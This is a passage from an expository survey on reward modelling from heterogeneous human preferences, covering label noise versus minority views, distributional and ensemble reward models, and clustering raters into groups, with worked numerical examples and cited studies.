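For any flip rate f below one half, the observed win rate still increases with the true win rate p. A response that won 90% of the time wins 66% of the time after 30% of labels flip, so it stays ahead, but by less. As Shen and colleagues added noise, their models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. Borda scores behave the same way because they are average win probabilities. Random flips at a constant rate therefore shrink the differences between scores without changing their order, so enough data will still reveal the right ranking.

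Unlike label noise, a minority's choices aren't random. If the running example had only group A, X would have a Borda score of nearly 1.00 and Y a score of 0.49. If 40% of group A's choices were then flipped at random, the scores would be 0.60 and 0.50, and X would still win. But if group B makes up 40% of the raters instead, Y wins, because B's choices consistently favour Y and count against X. So the finding that reward models tolerate 40% random noise doesn't mean a developer can ignore a 40% minority.

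### Would filtering remove minority views?

Some developers try to find bad labels and delete them. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that flags probable labelling errors, on five preference datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, but 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, which draws on Reddit.

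The flagged labels are unlikely to all be mistakes. Flipping a coin to choose between two responses would be wrong 50% of the time, so a dataset with 48% errors would contain almost no information. More likely, many of the flagged labels record tastes that can't be predicted from the text alone.

Pan and colleagues also propose a training method that leaves out suspicious labels. It pairs labelled responses with the reward model's own predictions, and each pairing has a cost:

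cost = (distance between the two texts) + (difference between the label and the predicted score)

The method pairs only a chosen share of the data, say 60%, and picks the pairings that fit best. A label that contradicts the prevailing view of similar texts fits poorly, so it tends to be left unpaired. Pan and colleagues report that this beats earlier ways of handling noisy labels on a range of benchmarks.

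Their theory assumes that every response has one true score and defines noise as any departure from it. The cost does not depend on who gave a label or why, so the method would tend to remove both a careless rater's label and a minority's considered one if both contradict the consensus. In the running example, leaving out 40% of the labels could remove most of group B's votes for Y over X. A benchmark with one correct answer per question would then show an improvement, because it also counts the lost views as errors.

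The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement and kept about 10,000. Zhang and colleagues restored the missing pairs and attributed most of the disagreement to differing preferences. Filtering by agreement is safest when a question has one checkable answer. For other questions, a developer could first check whether the flagged labels cluster around particular raters or topics, since random mistakes should not.

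### What one choice per rater cannot show

If a developer has no repeat answers from raters, no reasons for their choices and no record of who made each choice, even unlimited data of this kind leaves important questions open. This can be seen in two small populations where each person compares a long, a medium and a short answer to the same question.

| Population | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
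| Indifferent: everyone | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Split: half the people | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Split: the other half | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Every comparison comes out 50 to 50 in both populations. People in the indifferent population choose at random, while in the split population those who like long answers cancel out those who like short ones. Every answer has an average reward of 3 in both cases, so the utilitarian rule ranks them all equally. In the split population, the maximin rule prefers the medium answer to a long one, because a long answer gives half the people a reward of 0 while the medium answer gives everyone 3. A developer therefore can't apply the maximin rule without knowing which population is the real one.

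Slightly richer questions separate them easily. These figures follow from the Bradley–Terry model, and for response times from a related model explained below.

| What the developer records | Indifferent | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer when comparing long with short twice | 50% | 99.5% |
| Consistent taste for longer or shorter across two comparisons (long with medium, medium with short) | 50% | 91% |
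| Medium is the favourite of the three | 33% | 5% |
| Average time to choose between long and short, relative to the indifferent population | 1 | 0.33 |

The middle answer is the most informative because it wins half of its comparisons in both populations, but hardly anyone in the split population likes it best.

### What is enough

Several recent papers prove general versions of these results. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, describe each response by a list of features and each rater by a list of weights w, so that a rater's reward is the weighted sum of the features. If half the raters have weights w and the other half have −w, a pair whose rewards differ by t for the first half gets a vote share of

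½ σ(t) + ½ σ(−t) = ½

because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). This holds for every pair and every w. A public divided over length therefore produces exactly the same data as one divided over politeness.

If each rater picks a favourite from three responses, one choice per rater is enough to determine the whole distribution of weights that raters place on the responses' features, given unlimited raters. Chidambaram and colleagues take the proof of this from earlier work in econometrics. It requires that the responses vary enough in all their features, that the developer assign them without regard to raters' tastes, and that extreme weights be rare enough.

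A proof that the information is in the data doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will find it, and in practice the gain from offering three options instead of two was modest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personality types, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per user. They used an algorithm to sort the users into types and trained a policy for each type. For the opposite types, the policies predicted 51.5% and 55.0% of choices correctly with two options, and 58.4% for both with three. Accuracy for the third type fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Policies trained on a large amount of data with the true types known reached 76.0% and 77.3% for the opposite types.

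Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different method in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*. They assume that rewards across the population follow a joint normal distribution, so a person who likes one response may be more or less likely to like another. Infinitely many patterns of correlation can fit the same comparisons between two responses, but choices among three responses determine the pattern uniquely. Their method improved predictions of individual preferences on several real datasets.

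Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that if each rater makes one ordinary comparison of two responses, the average preference can be recovered but the spread around it cannot. Two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. One is also enough if raters respond only when they strongly prefer one side, and many datasets already record the strength of a preference.

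Response times can indicate how strongly raters prefer an option without asking them extra questions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold, b for the first option or −b for the second. The evidence drifts at a speed equal to the difference in rewards, v. The probability of choosing the first option is then σ(2bv), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a scale factor. People with strong preferences reach a threshold sooner, so a fast choice indicates a large difference in rewards.

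Echenique and colleagues weight each choice by a factor that depends on how long it took, and prove that the weighted average equals the true average difference in rewards. They estimate the threshold from the same data, relying mainly on the fastest responses. One choice from each anonymous rater is enough. In simulations and on real choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones, the method did as well as a version that was given the threshold in advance, while estimates from choices alone stayed biased.

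This approach works only if all raters share the same threshold. Otherwise, a hasty rater would appear to have strong preferences and a careful one weak preferences. The money choices were also much quicker to read than two long chatbot answers. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but preference datasets for language models don't usually record response times, so nobody knows yet how well the approach works on them.

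### Why the results seem to conflict

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) states that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous choices, as Siththaranjan and colleagues had also found. Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per rater is enough, but they assume that every rater's vector of weights has the same magnitude, meaning that all raters care equally strongly, so both results are right.

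To see what this assumption does, suppose each rater compares two responses whose features differ in a random direction q, and we record q if they prefer the first response and −q if they prefer the second. Averaged over many questions, a rater's records point in the same direction as their weight vector, because the components perpendicular to it cancel out. Averaging over raters then gives the average direction of their weights. But the records don't depend on the length of a rater's weight vector, so a rater who cares ten times as much counts the same as everyone else. Ignoring length loses nothing if all the weight vectors are equally long.

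In the running example, the two groups' preferences are not equally strong. Subtracting each group's mean reward and rescaling the results so that their squares add up to 1 gives X, Y and Z scores of 0.75, −0.09 and −0.66 from group A, and −0.57, 0.79 and −0.23 from group B. The averages are 0.22, 0.26 and −0.48, so Y comes first, although X has the higher average on the original scale. An average that treats all preferences as equally strong can pick a different response than the utilitarian rule does.

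The papers also differ in how they treat noise. In the main results of Ge and colleagues, raters never make mistakes, so the two comparisons must be different, because repeating a question would reveal nothing new. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that raters choose noisily in the way the Bradley–Terry model describes. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use a single random draw for each choice to represent both a person's tastes and their momentary mood. All three proofs recover how preferences vary once the form of the noise is known, but none measures the noise. If real raters are more careless than a model assumes, the extra carelessness will be mistaken for differences in preference. Ge and colleagues extend their results to noisy choices, but the developer still has to supply a model of the noise, and only repeat answers from the same rater can test that model directly.

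For many developers, the practical remedy is simpler than these proofs suggest: store an anonymous code for each rater, which takes little extra work, and repeat a small sample of the questions later to see how often raters change their minds. Chidambaram and colleagues note that many varied comparisons from one person are enough to identify that person's weights, although the number required grows with the number of features. The contractors in Ouyang and colleagues' study each handled roughly 800 prompts on average. Yet preference datasets typically don't record who made each choice, as Ge and colleagues point out.

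## What does a reward model that predicts a distribution add?

A pooled reward model can give the same score to a response that everyone finds passable and to one that half the raters love and half hate. A distributional reward model gives each response a spread of possible scores, narrow in the first case and wide in the second, and it can learn this without knowing who made each choice. The developer can see from the spread that a response divides people, but the spread affects the trained policy only if the developer also uses it to score responses.

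### Learning a spread from choices

Siththaranjan and colleagues call this approach distributional preference learning and tested two versions. The mean-and-variance version describes each response y by a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ(y) and standard deviation s(y). To predict a choice, it imagines drawing one score for each response and letting the higher score win:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = Φ( (μ(y₁) − μ(y₂)) / √(s(y₁)² + s(y₂)²) )

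Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below t. If a rater prefers y₁, the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, as in ordinary training.

In the running example, X has an average reward of 6.4 and a standard deviation of 4.4, because group A's reward is 10 and group B's is 1. Y has an average of 4.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The model therefore predicts that X beats Y with probability Φ(2/4.44), or 67%. If X's spread were as narrow as Y's, the same gap of 2 between the means would give Φ(2/0.69), or 99.8%. A large variance pulls the prediction towards 50%. It also reduces the loss from an unexpected choice, so a rater who picks Y adds 1.1 to the loss under the wide spread and 6.2 under the narrow one.

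Moving the means closer together would also make a choice of Y less surprising, so one pair of responses can't reveal the spread. The other pairs can. Y beats Z 97% of the time, while X beats Y 61% of the time but beats Z only 71% of the time. No set of single rewards fits all three figures. A mean-and-variance model fits them with means of 5.2, 2.7 and 0 for X, Y and Z, and standard deviations of 9.5, 1 and 1. Its means put X first, as the utilitarian rule does, whereas the pooled reward model puts Y first. (This is luck, since no method can always recover the order of the averages from such data.)

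The categorical version replaces the bell curve with a fixed list of possible scores u₁, …, uₙ and gives each a probability. Siththaranjan and colleagues used ten scores. If a rater prefers y₁ to y₂, the loss is

−log Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(y₁) · pⱼ(y₂) · w(i, j)

where w(i, j) is 1 if uᵢ is greater than uⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. This version can represent a split directly, by putting 60% of X's probability on a score of 10 and 40% on a score of 1. With Y at 4 and 5 in the same proportions, it predicts that X wins 60% of the time, close to the true 61%.

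Both versions draw the two scores independently, but real raters' scores are correlated. The raters who give X its low score are the same ones who give Z its high score, and separate distributions for X and Z leave out that link. Even given the true distributions, the categorical version would predict that X wins 84% of the time, when the true figure is 71%. Fitted spreads can therefore reproduce the votes without matching raters' actual rewards.

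To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues borrow r-squared from regression:

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + average of s²)

Var(μ) is the variance of the mean scores across responses. An r² of 1 means the visible text explains all the variation in scores, and lower values mean that something hidden, such as who is judging, explains more of it. For the true rewards in the running example, Var(μ) is 5.4 and the average of s² is 6.9, so r² is 0.44.

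### The helpfulness and harmlessness experiment

The first large test, in 2023, used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had judged half of its comparisons by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on both halves without indicating which standard applied to each comparison. At first the prompts often revealed the standard, because most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. The experiment therefore tested conflict between two sets of instructions, which is only analogous to conflict between groups of people.

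The mean-and-variance version gave an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined, so it detected the conflict. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 on the same datasets. Because its 0.53 came from the harmlessness data alone, where raters applied a single standard, the same r² can indicate mixed standards in one version but not in the other. r² is therefore only useful for comparing datasets under the same version.

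The second test used 187 jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each came with one safe and one unsafe response, and the test measured how often a reward model scored the unsafe one higher.

| Reward model | Training data | Score used | Prefers unsafe response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | Single reward | 52.4% | 72.6% |
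| Standard | Harmlessness | Single reward | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | Single reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | Both | 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When responses were scored by the mean of the predicted distribution, both distributional models preferred the unsafe response more often than the standard model did. They did better than the standard model only when Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by its 0.01 quantile, the value that only 1% of the predicted scores fall below. The gain therefore came from the cautious scoring rule, which needs a distribution, and not from predicting a distribution alone. Cautious scoring did not reduce the categorical model's accuracy on helpfulness, though that accuracy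 was already two points below the standard model's.

One of the prompts asked for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the article a higher mean score than a refusal, but also a much wider spread, because the article was both helpful and harmful. The refusal therefore scored higher at the low quantile. The experiment measured only how reward models rank responses, and Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot with them.

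### How low-quantile scoring differs from maximin

Scoring by a low quantile resembles the maximin rule. If a model learned the true rewards in the running example, the 0.01 quantiles would be 1 for X, 4 for Y and 0 for Z. Each is the reward from the group that likes that response least, so both rules pick Y.

Over several prompts, low-quantile scoring and the maximin rule can select different answers, because the low quantile can reflect a different group's ratings on each prompt. Suppose there are two groups of equal size and two prompts. On each prompt, the policy can give a compromise worth 4 to both groups or a divisive answer worth 10 to one group and 0 to the other. Low-quantile scoring selects the compromise both times. If the divisive answers favour different groups, giving both answers yields an average of 5 for each group, so the maximin rule selects them. If they favour the same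 group, the other group would average 0, so the maximin rule selects the compromises. A distributional reward model can't distinguish the two cases, because each divisive answer has the same distribution of ratings in both.

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, raise this objection for tasks that involve a sequence of actions, such as controlling a robot. They don't consider it a problem for single chatbot answers. It becomes a problem if the developer cares about how a group fares across many prompts.

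Scoring by the 0.01 quantile ignores a group that makes up half a percent of raters, whereas the maximin rule protects any group the developer has defined, however small. But low-quantile scoring doesn't require the developer to define groups.

The assumed shape of the distribution can also mislead. In the Pell Grant example, showing the information lowers the score by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 10 for the other 20%. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance has a 0.01 quantile of −9, although nobody loses more than 1. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, a large benefit to a few people looks like a risk of a large loss. The categorical version could represent the true distribution and would give −1. Leaving the information out scores 0, which is higher than either result, so a cautious developer would withhold it from the students who need it.

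### Noise also widens the spread

The main weakness of distributional preference learning is that the variance it predicts mixes label noise with disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately count raters' random errors as hidden context, along with differences in values. A long proof that raters struggle to check can therefore get as wide a spread as a joke that half of them find offensive. Low-quantile scoring penalises both, which pushes the policy away from answers that are merely hard to judge.

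This matters less if a developer uses the spread to find divisive cases for review. Zhang and colleagues trained distributional reward models on every rater's label. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, these models scored 0.16 higher than standard reward models at distinguishing pairs of responses that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. They then used such a model to search a benchmark that relies on an AI judge, and found prompts where the judge gave systems lower scores for refusing an unsafe request or asking for clarification of an ambiguous one.

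In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) instead assume that raters share one reward but differ in how reliably they judge it. They estimate that reward and the raters' reliability in each context, then compute a confidence interval for the reward and choose responses with the highest lower bound. The interval measures uncertainty about the reward and shrinks as data accumulate, while the spread in distributional preference learning would remain even with unlimited data. The method suits tasks where raters differ in expertise, but it would treat a dispute over values as unreliable judging.

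### Fixing the scale and the shape

Choices alone also don't determine the scale of the spread. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation changes none of the predicted probabilities, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. In their experiments, the plain mean-and-variance model did about as well as a Bradley–Terry model, and its means and standard deviations were strongly correlated.

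Their remedy is to add two coarse labels for each response, recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the probabilities of passing the two thresholds. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s · z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 2 and 4, and a response has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of passing the second. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so the response has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 2. If it had a 98% chance of passing the lower threshold, the mean would still be 4 but the standard deviation would be about 1.

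The labels in the experiments came from an existing reward model or from AI judges. With labels from the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a small reward model trained on MultiPref scored 80.4% on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for Bradley–Terry. On PPE-P, which tests agreement with human preferences, it scored 58.2%, compared with 59.3% for Bradley–Terry. When trained on HelpSteer3, it beat Bradley–Terry by 4.4 points on RewardBench and 0.5 points on PPE-P. Some of the gain may come from the judge's knowledge of what makes a good answer. Because the judge gives one verdict per response, the fitted spread may also partly reflect how predictable the judge is, rather than how much people disagree, which is what the developer wants to know.

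In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) present a reward model that can predict a distribution with several peaks. Each run starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, guided by a language model's encoding of the prompt and response, until a score remains. They compared the scores from 32 runs with the repeated human ratings in their version of HelpSteer2, which run from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, the average distance between predicted and human ratings was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that gives every response the same overall distribution.

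Separate peaks in the predicted distribution are some evidence that human raters disagree, but not a reliable sign of it. The model predicted separate peaks for 63% of the responses that people gave both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of the responses whose ratings were within a point of each other.

Cautious scoring, which here meant subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each response's mean, improved response selection by only 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points, much less than in 2023. The benchmarks were ordinary ones, without the conflict between standards that Siththaranjan and colleagues had built into their data. The spread was more useful for deciding when to abstain. When Wang and colleagues set aside the 30% of helpfulness pairs with the most uncertain predictions, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1%.

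### Ensembles that reproduce the vote

A spread for each response doesn't link a rater's opinion of one response to their opinion of another. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep such links by training several complete reward models, each of which ranks all responses. Every reward model rⱼ has a weight αⱼ, and the ensemble predicts the share of raters who prefer y₁ by a weighted vote:

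p̂(y₁ ≻ y₂) = Σⱼ αⱼ · 1[rⱼ(y₁) > rⱼ(y₂)]

The bracket is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the mean squared difference between its predicted share and the true share of raters is at most ε.

If every rater in the running example always chose the response they like better, two reward models would match the votes perfectly. One, with a weight of 0.6, would rank the responses X, Y, Z, and the other, with a weight of 0.4, would rank them Y, Z, X. The developer could then train a policy on each. Letting users choose between the policies would give group A its 10 and group B its 5. Picking a policy at random for each request, using the weights as probabilities, would give group A an average of 7.6 and group B an average of 2.6.

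A small ensemble is enough for approximate calibration. If an ensemble gives equal weight to the reward functions of k randomly drawn raters, its expected squared error on a pair with a true share of p is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five reward models can therefore bring the average squared error down to 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points. But Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble in general, even for a single prompt with known vote shares, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

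There is a proof that a developer can remove reward models that disagree with raters unusually often, though doing so makes calibration somewhat worse. This keeps out extreme views, but it could also remove a reward model that represents a small minority.

In practice, the ensemble is trained one model at a time. The first model fits the observed vote shares, and each later one fits the remaining error, after which all the weights are readjusted. Ensembles of up to eight models were tested on four datasets, one of which used scores from AI models in place of human votes. Two to four models were enough to beat the lowest error that any single deterministic reward model could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six.

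That limit is easier to beat than it sounds, because a deterministic model predicts that everyone will prefer the response it scores higher. When raters split 60 to 40 on a pair, its squared error is at least 0.16. A single Bradley–Terry model could predict 60% and have no error on that pair. The result shows that a few policies can represent a divided public better than one policy that always sides with the majority, but not that ensembles predict votes better than one model that outputs probabilities.

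Matching the votes also doesn't guarantee that the ensemble contains the views people hold, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier example of a population split over answer length, people divide evenly on every comparison, so an ensemble with one model ranking medium, long, short and another ranking short, long, medium would be perfectly calibrated. Half of its policies would give the medium answer, which hardly anyone in that population likes best.

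### Pareto-optimal preference learning

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also train a set of reward models, but they treat each recorded preference as a test that a reward model passes or fails, rather than trying to match vote shares. A reward model is Pareto-optimal if no other passes all the tests it passes and at least one more. When raters make no mistakes, the best reward model for each group is Pareto-optimal, so the method searches for a varied set of such models.

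It does this by lexicase selection, a technique from evolutionary computing. The procedure shuffles the preferences and goes through them in order. At each one it discards the candidate reward models that fail, unless all of them fail. When one candidate remains or the preferences run out, it saves a survivor, reshuffles and starts again. It then adds small random changes to the saved models and repeats the process. Because each shuffle puts different preferences first, a minority's preferences sometimes take priority.

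A reward model can be Pareto-optimal without representing anyone. In the running example, suppose a shuffle starts with a group A member choosing X over Y, then a group B member choosing Z over X. The only ranking consistent with both choices is Z, X, Y, which puts each group's least-preferred response above Y, the compromise. A careless label at the start of a shuffle can distort the ranking in a similar way.

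On the jailbreak test, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues applied the method to the last layer of an existing reward model, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor. When responses were scored by the average across the set, it rated the unsafe response higher 17.6% of the time, with a helpfulness accuracy of 66.1%. Scoring by the 10th percentile lowered these figures to 15.0% and 65.7%. Most of the improvement over the standard model's 25.1% came before any cautious scoring, whereas in distributional preference learning most of it came from cautious scoring. The categorical model's 13.4% is still the lowest rate for a model trained on the combined data, but on 187 prompts the difference from 15.0% is only three responses.

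## How are separate reward models learned for different groups?

A distributional reward model or an ensemble can show that raters disagree without any record of who they are. A developer who knows which group each rater belongs to can instead fit a separate reward model to each group's choices. In the running example, with Z's reward set to 0, a model fitted to group A's choices would give X a reward of 10 and Y a reward of 4, and one fitted to group B's choices would give X −1 and Y 3. Each model matches its group's true rewards up to a constant, and the developer can then choose openly how to combine them. It is difficult to decide who belongs to which group and to get enough data from each.

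### What pooling costs a minority

Chakraborty and colleagues used simulated raters to measure the harm from pooling. Building on a dataset by Jang and colleagues, they had GPT-4 compare answers while following one of two opposed instructions. One group of raters preferred answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field could. A second pair of groups wanted either concise or very informative answers, and a third wanted either friendly, funny answers or unfriendly ones. Each group had 40 raters, 30 for training and 10 for testing.

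They trained pooled reward models on the first pair of groups at four group ratios and checked how often each model predicted each group's choices. The last column of this table is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by group size.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy on majority | Accuracy on minority | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
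| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

As the ratio of majority to minority data rose from 1:1 to 10:1, the pooled model's accuracy fell 28 points for the minority and rose only 5 for the majority. Most of the minority's loss had occurred by 2:1, when the minority still supplied a third of the data but the model predicted its choices slightly worse than a coin flip would. A developer who tested the model on data with the same mix of raters might not notice, because the weighted accuracy is almost the same at 10:1 as at 1:1.

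The two groups disagreed less than their instructions suggest. When they disagree about a pair, a reward model can be right for only one of them, so if they disagreed about every pair, its accuracies for the two groups would add up to 100%. At a 1:1 ratio, the accuracies add up to 137%. If both groups judged similar pairs, they must have agreed on at least 37% of them, presumably because some answers were simply better.

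Chakraborty and colleagues also proved that more data can't close the gap. Suppose the pooled model reproduces the pool's vote shares exactly, and let η be a group's share of the raters. With two groups, the model's predictions then differ from a group's own choice probabilities by (1 − η) times the difference between the groups. In the running example, the pool's 60.6% vote for X over Y is 39 points off for group A and 59 points off for group B. The theorem turns this into a lower bound on the distance between the pooled model's parameters and the group's own:

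distance ≥ ε(1 − η) / (4D)

Here ε measures how far the group's choice probabilities differ from those of the others, and D is a limit on the size of the features that describe a response. The bound concerns how well the model predicts a group's choices, not whether the group gets the answer it likes. In the running example, pooling picked Y, the minority's favourite, even though it predicts the minority's choices worse.

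### Groups defined by known traits

The most direct way to form groups is to ask raters about themselves, as the public preference dataset PRISM does. *PRISM-X* (2026) reproduces one rater's record, which describes a retired man aged 55 to 64 who has a vocational education, has never married and is a native English speaker. He also wrote a short statement of his values, saying that people achieve more when they work together. *PRISM-X* compares methods that personalise a model from such demographic data with methods that use a written profile.

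Grouping people by traits lets a developer place a new user in a group before that user has compared any responses, and it lets people outside the company see which groups the system considers. But the traits have to predict what people want from a model, and the evidence that they do is mixed. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) cites studies that link raters' backgrounds to how they label hate speech, sentiment and ideology. Its own analysis found no relevant association, as did some earlier work, and other researchers have turned to differences within demographic groups.

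Some studies report that a model predicts labels better when it sees raters' demographics as well as the text. *Beyond Demographics* points out that several of these studies did not compare this with giving the model an anonymous ID for each rater. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the model is learning how groups label text or how individual raters do. Six traits with five possible values each allow 15,625 combinations, so a full set of traits can be enough to identify a single rater.

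If raters are split by a trait unrelated to their tastes, each group's reward model has the same problem as a single model for everyone, with less data to learn from. Suppose the developer in the running example groups raters by age, and 60% of both younger and older raters have group A's tastes. Each age group then votes the same way as the whole pool, so both reward models rank Y above X. The split helps if 80% of younger raters and 40% of older raters have group A's tastes, because the younger group's model then puts X first and the older group's puts Y first. But a fifth of the younger raters and two fifths of the older ones still get a model fitted mostly to the choices of people with different tastes.

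### Groups discovered from choices

The alternative is to ignore raters' traits and group them by how they choose. Chakraborty and colleagues use a version of expectation-maximisation, a general method for fitting a model when some information is missing. Here the missing information is each rater's group. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm then alternates between two steps.

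1. Assign each rater to the reward model that best explains their choices. For each model, add up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the rater's choices. The rater joins the group with the highest total.
2. Refit each reward model to the choices of the raters now assigned to it, using the ordinary logistic loss.

The procedure stops when the groups stop changing. If the refitting is done fully, no step makes the fit worse. The final grouping can still depend on the starting models, and poor ones can lead to a poor split.

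Suppose the two models already match the groups in the running example, and a rater has picked Y over X, Z over X and Y over Z. Group B's model gives these three choices a combined probability of about 68%, while group A's model gives them about one in nine million, so the first step assigns the rater to group B.

A rater who has compared only Y with Z is much harder to place. Members of A pick Y 98% of the time, and members of B pick it 95% of the time. The algorithm therefore assigns anyone who picks Y to A, including nearly all of B's members. It needs several comparisons from each rater, on questions that divide the groups, and a record of which comparisons came from the same person.

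*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that pairwise choices cannot reveal hidden types of rater, but this is true only when the data is anonymous and each rater makes only one comparison.

*MiCRo* (2025) takes a different approach and groups the comparisons themselves. It models the chance of a choice as a weighted mixture of K Bradley–Terry models:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = Σₖ wₖ(x) · σ(rₖ(x, y₁) − rₖ(x, y₂))

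The weights wₖ(x) depend on the prompt, so one kind of preference can dominate on medical questions and another on jokes. This is more realistic than assuming that a rater's group explains all their choices. But if one person's comparisons aren't linked to each other, the data may fit many different mixtures. In the running example, a mixture of two reward models has five unknowns (two reward differences in each model and the share of one group), but the pool's votes supply only three numbers. Similar prompts add information, but not always enough to determine the mixture.

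Clustering also doesn't label the groups it finds. It separates raters by whatever difference best explains their choices, which may not be the one a developer cares about. Length was the most common source of disagreement in the data that Zhang and colleagues studied, so an algorithm set to find two groups might well separate people who like long answers from people who like short ones, with members of every community in each cluster. A cluster could also consist of raters who misread the instructions in the same way.

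### From simulated raters to real ones

On the simulated data, the algorithm had placed every rater in the correct group after the fourth round, for all three pairs of groups. But Chakraborty and colleagues made the task fairly easy. They told the algorithm that there were two groups and split the 60 training raters evenly between them. Every rater in a group was GPT-4 following the same instruction, so tastes didn't vary within groups. The test shows that the method works when clean groups exist, but it doesn't show whether the algorithm would find a minority that makes up a tenth of the raters, which is where pooling did the most damage.

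Real raters provide a harder test because nobody knows their true groups. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. It took the five raters who had made the most comparisons, sampled 5,373 training comparisons from each, and trained three kinds of reward model: one for everybody, one for each of two clusters, and one for each rater. With Llama 3 8B as the base model, both the clustered and the individual models predicted choices on held-out data significantly better than the pooled model.

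The result is good evidence that real raters differ in lasting ways, because random mistakes would not carry over to new comparisons. It is weaker evidence that raters fall into groups. Five raters are too few to show much about how tastes cluster in a population, and the individual models also beat the pooled one, as they would if every rater had different tastes. These raters had supplied far more data than most raters do.

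Larger tests on real people come from work on recommendation. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) used k-means, a standard clustering method, to group about 6,000 users of a film site with similar profiles. They judged each response against the past average for the user's cluster, rather than training separate reward models, so that hard-to-please users would not drag down the training signal. The trained model correctly picked a user's next film from four candidates 65.8% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained the ordinary way. Using ten clusters also worked better than using one.

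The same researchers had no user profiles for a set of book reviews, so they grouped the reviews by star rating. A reader who loves one novel and hates another therefore belongs to two groups. This grouping may help a model imitate reviews, but we can learn little from it about which people share preferences.

### Bias and variance

Splitting raters into groups reduces bias but increases variance. A reward model trained on all the raters' comparisons is biased because it describes an average that may fit nobody. A separate model for each group avoids this bias but has higher variance, meaning that chance affects it more, because it learns from fewer comparisons.

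Whether splitting the data by group helps depends partly on how many judgements each group provides. Suppose a developer has 1,000 judgements of one pair of responses, and members of the majority prefer the first response 60% of the time, while members of the minority prefer it 50% of the time. If 25 of the judgements come from the minority, an estimate from those alone will typically be off by 10 percentage points. The pooled estimate will be close to 60%, which is also about 10 points off for the minority, so splitting gains nothing. With 100 judgements from the minority, the separate estimate is typically off by 5 points and the pooled one by 9, so splitting is clearly better. If the groups differed more, splitting would help with less data.

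Park and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off for clustering. One term in their bound on the total error grows with the number of clusters and shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons. Another term measures how much the raters within a cluster differ, and it shrinks as the number of clusters grows. The best number of clusters therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on how many kinds of people there are.

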